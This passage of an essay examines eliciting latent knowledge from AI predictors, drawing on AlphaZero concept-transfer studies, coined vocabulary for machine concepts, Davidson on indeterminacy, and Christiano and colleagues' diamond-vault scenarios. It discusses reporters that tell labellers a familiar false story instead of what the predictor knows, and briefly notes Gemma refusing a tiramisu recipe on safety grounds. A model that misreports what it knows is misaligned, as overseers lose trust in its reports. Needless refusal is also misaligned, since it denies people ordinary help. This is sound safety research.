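Chess is a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts, because people have studied it for centuries and machines play it better. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in deeper layers. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations, though the network might instead have kept the human concepts in a form that was harder to detect.

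A more direct test is to extract an unfamiliar concept and try to teach it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, did this with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself without any human games. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it preferred, *z*⁺, with those along a worse one, *z*⁻. They then searched for a list of numbers *v*, mostly zeros, that scored the preferred continuation at least as high at every step *t*:

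$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

Each such list was a candidate concept. The researchers tested whether a concept was useful by trying to teach it to an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's moves in positions exemplifying the concept. They trained the early version on some of these positions and tested it on others. It learned faster from the concept's positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The researchers tested whether a concept was new by checking whether activations from AlphaZero's games could account for it better than activations from human games. The teaching test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

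Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts each, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
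| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the natural one. The advanced pawn exposed Black's king enough for White to later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and gain an advantage. Players know each of these ideas separately, but the combination seemed unnatural to the grandmaster.

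These results are encouraging, but only four players took part, and all of them studied AlphaZero's solutions, so there is no comparison with players who studied something else. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. Even a real improvement would show only that a player's choices had moved closer to AlphaZero's, and a similar human idea might have the same effect on a few puzzles. The researchers also selected concepts that another network could learn, so the study cannot show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

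The method still bears on Davidson's argument. When the early version of AlphaZero improved on new positions, researchers had evidence that there was something to teach before any human understood it. The early version corresponds to the Saturnians, except that nobody has to interpret its testimony, because anyone can check its moves.

The grandmasters also learned the concepts without definitions. The researchers never named the concepts for them, and found it hard to describe one in English without oversimplifying it. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word.

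### Coining words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) turn that suggestion into a research programme in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that people and machines use different concepts, and that we should coin words for machine concepts as we do for anything we need to mention often. A new word would also discourage researchers from assuming that a state they have labelled "sentiment" matches the human concept.

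Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The training data pair a preferred response with a rejected one, and the word comes to stand for whatever separates them. They tried three words on Google's Gemma model:

- **Length.** In requests for responses of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words, a new word replaced "ensure". Gemma never met these limits with the ordinary word, but often did with the new one.
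- **Variety.** Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It favoured 5 and 7 so heavily that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Random guessing would reach 69% after ten guesses. A word trained to elicit different responses made Gemma's guesses much more varied.
- **Gemma's own idea of a good response.** The researchers had Gemma score its own responses, then trained a word on its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Requests for an "extremely" good response in this sense received an average score of 3.8 out of 5, against 3.2 for "extremely not" good. Asked for a tiramisu recipe of the second sort, Gemma refused on safety grounds.

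The last result suggests that a coined word can combine with ordinary ones, since the training never included "not". But only the third word conveys anything from a machine to people, while the first two convey human wishes to a machine. People still have to work out what the third word means from examples, as Quine's linguist did with "gavagai".

Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long English description may exist for any concept. If so, a coined word saves effort, much as "house" does, but expresses nothing new. They also accept that having a word for something does not mean we understand it. A learner must already know enough to grasp the concept with help, as the grandmasters did.

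Some contents may not suit words. Chalmers points out that a mouse's mental map can be accurate or inaccurate without being built like a sentence. He suggests specifying such contents in another form, for example as a spatial structure or the set of possible situations in which the representation would be correct. A thought log could use such forms where English has no equivalent, but its readers would need to understand them.

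### What a reporter can do with the sentences we have

A reporter can often answer a familiar question without expressing the concept behind the answer. Suppose no English sentence expresses the predictor's state *K*. *K* leaves open ten equally likely situations, and the diamond is gone in nine of them. A direct translator can report a 90% chance that the diamond is gone, and the owner can reject the plan without knowing anything else about *K*.

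The owner loses more when asking why the diamond will disappear. If *K* is missing from our vocabulary but people could learn it, a reporter limited to existing sentences has to use a long description or a rough approximation. Developers could do better by teaching people the concept through examples and then naming it. The obstacle is the computation required. Christiano and colleagues suggest that training a network to explain why each protein folds as it does might take far more computation than training one only to predict the folds. They are more hopeful about understanding a model that already exists. They suggest that if aliens gave us the program that simulates our universe, we might match its parts to familiar things within a few years, even though discovering its rules ourselves could have taken tens of thousands.

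If humans cannot learn *K*, the reporter cannot explain it to them. It can still give the probability that the diamond remains in the vault, and could truthfully add that the owner cannot understand the cause. But a labeller may well prefer a familiar story about a burglar, and training would then reward the reporter for giving that story.

Developers may find it hard to tell whether a concept is beyond human reach, because people can also fail to learn a concept that is taught badly. Teaching the same concept to a second network, as Schut and colleagues did, would help to narrow down the cause. If the network learns it from the same examples and people repeatedly do not, the examples contain enough to learn from, and the failure more likely comes from the people or from how they were taught.

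## For which questions does elicitation have a determinate answer?

A reporter can answer many questions without expressing all of the predictor's concepts, but only if those questions have definite answers. A mathematical standard for this comes from Jacques Hadamard, who in the early twentieth century called a problem well posed if it has exactly one solution and that solution changes only slightly when the data change slightly.

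Suppose someone calculates a car's speed from a record of its positions, each of which may be off by 1 cm. With a reading every hundredth of a second, the calculated speed may be off by 2 m/s, and with one every thousandth, by 20 m/s. Each record gives exactly one speed, but tiny errors in the recorded positions can make that speed worthless.

For a reporter, the data are the predictor's activations, the labelled answers and any other constraints on the mapping. A mapping is admissible if it satisfies all these constraints.

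| Condition | What it requires of a reporter | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | At least one admissible mapping answers the question. | Nothing in the predictor bears on the question. |
| Uniqueness | All admissible mappings give the same answer. | One mapping ties "the diamond" to the stone on the pedestal, and another ties it to the original atoms. |
| Stability | The answer about a given scene survives a few changed labels or a fresh training run. | Autoencoders that started from true and false summaries scored about equally well but made different claims. |

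Stability concerns the data used to select the mapping. A small change in the scene can still change the correct answer, as when a thief's hand closes on the diamond.

None of the conditions requires a unique mapping. Two mappings can differ over every word and still give the same answer to a question. Davidson thought this made Quine's thesis much less alarming.

### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Water freezes at 32° Fahrenheit and at 0° Celsius. Davidson points out in *What is present to the mind* that nobody sees a contradiction in this or concludes that temperature is unreal. The two scales use different numbers to record the same facts, and he thinks one person's sentences can likewise capture another's thoughts in more than one way. Pietroski (1994) spells out in *A Defense of Derangement* that even if no fact makes one scale the correct one, there may still be a fact about the temperature.

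Some comparisons of temperature depend on the scale and others do not.

| Scale | Morning | Noon | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 10° | 20° | 30° |
| Fahrenheit | 50° | 68° | 86° |

On both scales, the afternoon is warmest, and the temperature rises as much from morning to noon as from noon to afternoon. But the noon reading is twice the morning reading only in Celsius. In "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (1991), Davidson draws the general conclusion that "the invariant is the fact of the matter."

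What is invariant depends on which scales we allow. If we require zero to be the lowest possible temperature, only scales such as kelvin remain, and noon is about 3.5% hotter than the morning on all of them. Without that requirement, the question of what percentage hotter noon is has no definite answer.

Davidson applies the same reasoning to reference in "Indeterminism and Antirealism" (1997). An interpreter could take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. Like the permutations that change no answer, this reinterpretation is harmless, since "Rome is a city in Italy" remains true. But the interpreter has to stick to one interpretation. Combining the shifted "Rome" with the ordinary "is a city in Italy" makes the sentence false, just as it would be wrong to read 32° from a Fahrenheit thermometer and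 report it as 32°C.

In *Davidson and Indeterminacy of Meaning*, Baghramian objects that temperature scales are a poor model for interpretation. A simple formula converts one scale into another, and a correct reading stays correct after conversion. There may be no such formula for converting between rival interpretations of a whole language, and they may give the same sentence opposite truth values.

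Davidson partly concedes this. He calls the analogy imperfect because people can agree on how numbers work by talking, whereas trying to agree on how sentences work requires more interpretation. He also accepts that rival interpretations can differ on whether a remark is true. In the earlier case of someone who calls emeralds "blue", the remark is false if the word has its usual meaning and true if it means green.

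*On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) separates indeterminacy of reference from indeterminacy of truth and asks whether each has an equivalent in measurement. The Rome example resembles a change of scale but the emerald example does not, so the analogy with measurement is reassuring for only some questions. We need a way to tell which questions those are.

### The agreement test

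The analogy suggests a test. A question *q* about a given scene is determinate if every admissible mapping gives it the same answer, even if the mappings differ elsewhere:

$$q \text{ is determinate} \iff m(q) = m'(q) \text{ for all admissible mappings } m \text{ and } m'$$

David Lewis's more cautious suggestion about Karl was similar. He would attribute to Karl only what all the best schemes of interpretation agree on.

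Suppose that one night a machine replaces 60% of the diamond's carbon atoms, a few at a time, and a thief carries off the originals. The camera works normally and the predictor tracks every atom. Three mappings satisfy all the constraints:

- Mapping A ties "the diamond" to the stone that has been on the pedestal throughout.
- Mapping B ties "the diamond" to the original atoms, and places it wherever most of them are.
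- Mapping C is like A, except that each name refers to the spot one metre north of the thing it normally refers to, and every predicate shifts to compensate.

| Question | A | B | C | Determinate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a stone on the pedestal? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the owner's diamond on the pedestal? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Did a machine replace any of the stone's atoms? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
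| Did the camera show a false picture? | No | No | No | Yes |

Mapping C changes what every name refers to without changing any answer, so it is as harmless as a change of temperature scale. Mappings A and B disagree about whether the owner's diamond is on the pedestal. The owner does not need that answer, because the answer to the question about the atoms reveals that someone has interfered with the stone. But a reporter that had to answer yes or no about the owner's diamond would hide the fact that the answer depends on what counts as the same diamond.

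### Narrow elicitation

Christiano and colleagues reach a similar position without using Quine's terms. They aim for narrow elicitation, which covers only questions that already mean something to people and whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. A reporter does not have to settle matters of definition or explain new concepts.

The main question is why things look normal. If a video shows happy people, the ordinary explanation is that those people are safe and a working camera filmed them. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, the people might be actors or automata, or tiny computers might be controlling their neurons. A reporter has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from all of these. It does not have to describe what happened instead, and may even answer that the scene came about by chance.

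In one of their examples, an AI that models the world as constantly changing fields is asked whether this is the chair someone was sitting on a minute ago. Normally it should answer yes, because the chair's being the same one explains, in human terms, why it looks the same at 7:06 as at 7:05. If someone has secretly swapped it for an identical chair, answering that it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it is clearly wrong. If someone has replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, it may be unclear whether it is still the same chair, but answering that nothing has happened is just as wrong.

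In the ancient puzzle of the ship of Theseus, people gradually replace a ship's planks until none of the originals is left. Christiano and colleagues want to know why the ship still looks the same, which it does because people chose similar planks. They do not mind whether the AI calls it the same ship. In terms of the agreement test, they replace a question on which admissible mappings conflict with one on which the mappings agree.

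The same approach can require several steps. Suppose an AI makes a strawberry from scratch. Nobody has specified which arrangements of atoms count as strawberries, so "Is that really a strawberry?" may have no definite answer. But people can ask where it came from. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from the seed of another strawberry plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The manufactured strawberry has no such history, and the reporter's answers should reveal this, even if the only explanation it can give is that something beyond human understanding happened.

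### Miasma and partial reference

A human concept may also depend on a false theory. Suppose people believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to answer that miasma was present, because something real makes people fall ill together and "miasma" is the only word people have for it. If someone poisoned the guests instead, the AI should answer that there was no miasma, even though people might infer it from the same pattern of illness. But Christiano and colleagues would not reject a method for getting this case wrong, because the concept is not rich enough to support unambiguous claims.

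In 1973 Hartry Field described a similar problem in physics. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) explains, he argued that Newtonians' word "mass" partially refers to two quantities. One is proper mass, which does not depend on an object's speed, and the other is relativistic mass, which does:

$$\text{relativistic mass} = \frac{\text{proper mass}}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

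Here *v* is the object's speed and *c* is the speed of light. If a ball with a proper mass of 1 kg moves at 60% of the speed of light, its relativistic mass is 1.25 kg. A ball at rest with a proper mass of 1.1 kg has more proper mass but less relativistic mass. So when a Newtonian asks which ball has more mass, the question has no determinate answer. If the ball at rest had a proper mass of 2 kg, it would have more of both, and the question would have a determinate answer.

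*Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* makes the same point about "heavier than" before Newton, when people did not distinguish mass from weight. If an object on the moon is more massive than an object on earth but weighs less, no fact determines which is heavier in the older sense. The object on the moon is determinately heavier if it is more massive and weighs more.

"Miasma" could refer to, among other things, air that carries the flu virus or foul air from decaying matter. If the party took place beside an open drain, both may have been present, in which case the answer to "Was there miasma?" is yes on either reading. In a clean, fresh house, the virus may have been present without the foul air, and then the two readings give different answers. Christiano and colleagues want the answer based on the virus, because the virus explains the illness.

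The comparison with mass is imperfect. Each kind of mass fits most of what Newtonians believed about mass, but neither candidate for miasma fits nearly as well, since the virus does not come from decay and the smell does not cause flu. One could reasonably conclude that "miasma" refers to nothing, in which case the question fails Hadamard's condition of existence rather than uniqueness.

*Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton 2010) compares working out what a word refers to with counting coins by weight. If each coin weighs about 5 g and a bag of coins weighs 51 g, we infer that it holds ten coins, because there is no such thing as 10.2 coins. A word from a mistaken theory can likewise keep its reference if nothing else nearby fits better. "Miasma" could therefore refer to the virus despite people's errors, provided that foul air is a distant enough alternative.

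Papineau (1996) argues that definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise, but that this is usually harmless because it does not affect what the terms refer to. We need to refine a definition only when its imprecision does affect reference. By this standard, people could go on asking about miasma until an answer depended on which candidate they chose, and then ask whether the guests had caught the illness from one another.

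### When does the predictor know the answer?

A question may have a determinate answer that the predictor has never worked out. To show that a method of elicitation fails, Christiano and colleagues look for a case in which the reporter gives answer A although the predictor knew that A′ was better. They consider the case convincing if it has all these features:

1. The question is unambiguously about something in the real world, both in this case and in the relevant training examples.
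2. A and A′ are very different answers.
3. The thing in question has observable effects that people roughly understand.
4. The AI understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly where people can judge the answer for themselves.
5. The best forecasts depend on the thing in question.
6. Some feature of the AI's computation reliably varies with it, and this improves the forecasts.
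7. Because of that feature, the AI's forecast fits the actual world, where A′ is right, much better than it would fit a world where A was right.

Suppose a thief has put a screen in front of the camera, and the screen will flicker faintly at midnight. The predictor forecasts the flicker because it has inferred that the screen is there. The forecast would be wrong if the camera had a clear view of the room. If the reporter answers that the camera is showing the room, it has clearly failed to report something the predictor knows.

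These criteria work well for imaginary cases, where we can stipulate the facts, but they are much harder to apply to a real predictor. To learn whether some feature varies reliably with hidden tampering, the owner would need examples of tampering that someone had already detected.

### Who decides which mappings are admissible?

We assumed in the table that mappings A, B and C satisfied every constraint, but the result of the agreement test depends on what those constraints are. If we require only that a mapping fit the labelled answers, the human simulator is admissible. It disagrees with the direct translator about the 10 hidden thefts among the earlier 100 scenarios. The question of whether the diamond is there then has a determinate answer, by the agreement test, in the other 90 scenarios but not in these 10, which are the ones the owner most needs to ask about.

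That conclusion would be wrong, because in those 10 scenarios there is a fact about the diamond and the predictor has modelled it correctly. The mappings disagree because the constraints were too weak to exclude a bad one. This is underdetermination, which the test cannot distinguish from real indeterminacy.

Badly chosen constraints can also produce agreement on the wrong answer. If we admit only mappings that match human judgement in all 100 scenarios, the remaining mappings all give the same wrong answer about the 10 thefts. Likewise, if developers train ten reporters on the same labels and all ten agree, this should not reassure them, because all ten may be human simulators.

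The owner could still treat disagreement as a warning and reject any plan on which the mappings conflict. No hidden theft would then get through, provided that the direct translator was one of the mappings. But the owner would also lose safe plans. Suppose that 960 out of 1,000 plans are safe, and that one bad mapping wrongly reports a theft in 30% of the safe ones. The owner is left with 672 plans. With ten such mappings that make their mistakes independently, hardly any plans survive:

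$$960 \times 0.7^{10} \approx 27$$

The rule is therefore practical only if the constraints have already removed most of the bad mappings without removing the direct translator.

Quine would accept every mapping that fits all the behaviour, whereas Lewis would have kept looking for further constraints. Christiano and colleagues make human judgement the final arbiter until someone solves the problem. That is reasonable for their purposes, because a single clear failure refutes a method, and people can recognise one without settling the unclear cases. Human judgement is a much weaker basis for certifying a reporter, because nobody can rule out by inspection that another admissible mapping would give a different answer in unexamined cases.

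### Clear questions without clear counterparts

Even with the right constraints, a question that is unambiguous to people may have no determinate counterpart in the predictor. Suppose the diamond might have been swapped for a perfect replica before the footage began. The predictor would forecast the same video either way, so it represents both possibilities with a single state. The owner's question "Is that the real diamond?" is clear and has a true answer. But one mapping might give a 99% chance that the diamond is real, because replicas are rare, and another might give 50%, because the predictor's state favours neither possibility. Nothing in the predictor makes either figure the correct one.

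Under the criteria for knowledge, the predictor does not know whether the diamond is real, because the best forecasts do not depend on whether it is real. An honest reporter should say that the predictor does not know. The owner is still exposed to a thief with a perfect replica, and better translation could not change that.

A question may also seem unambiguous when it isn't. Before Newton, people would have thought "heavier than" was clear, because they had never compared an object on the moon with one on earth. Words such as "alive" or "the same person" may be ambiguous in a similar way, and a powerful AI could create the situations that expose the ambiguity.

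Christiano and colleagues reply that if it ever becomes ambiguous whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, so the AI does not need to answer correctly in such cases. This is sensible if the ambiguity prompts people to stop. But they will not stop if the reporter picks one of several admissible mappings and confidently answers that everyone is alive. To notice the problem, they would also have to ask whether anything unusual had happened to those people.

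### Is narrow elicitation enough for safety?

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that answers to ordinary questions are enough. They hope AI can protect people much as the SmartVault protects the diamond, and leave them time to grow wiser and decide what they want. They outline one way to build this into an AI's goals. A person uses the reporter to find out what would happen to possible versions of themselves over the next 24 hours, and chooses one of these versions to make later decisions. That version chooses another, and so on for many steps. The AI then takes the action it predicts the last person would prefer. At each step, people need to know only ordinary things, such as whether someone has eaten or been hurt.

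This would not protect people from subtle manipulation. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible designs a ten-second advertisement. Five years after seeing it, someone decides to devote their life to making paperclips, and nothing looks wrong at any point.

Narrow elicitation misses this because it lets a reporter treat causes that people do not understand as chance. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number and he answers "7" because of tiny machines in his brain. A reporter may attribute this to chance, since people have no better explanation for such choices. But if the machines make him answer "Paris" when she asks for the capital of France, the reporter would be wrong to give the usual explanation, that he learned it at school.

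Christiano and colleagues suggest detecting manipulation by comparing the person with versions of them who saw other advertisements. The person had no reason beforehand to prefer one advertisement to another. If nearly all the other versions think devoting one's life to paperclips is a bad idea, the one who disagrees has probably been manipulated.

This is another agreement test, with possible versions of a person in place of mappings, and its result also depends on which versions we include. Christiano and colleagues point out that most possible atmospheres might slowly drive people mad, so if we included a version of the person for each one, the sane versions would look like the exception. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give more weight to conditions close to those humans are adapted to.

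The comparison also requires the AI to work out what would have happened if other people or AI systems had acted differently, which may be a separate unsolved problem. Christiano and colleagues think the approach is plausible enough that researchers should not reject narrow elicitation for failing to detect manipulation. But their case that narrow elicitation is enough for safety depends on a second method, which they have only sketched.
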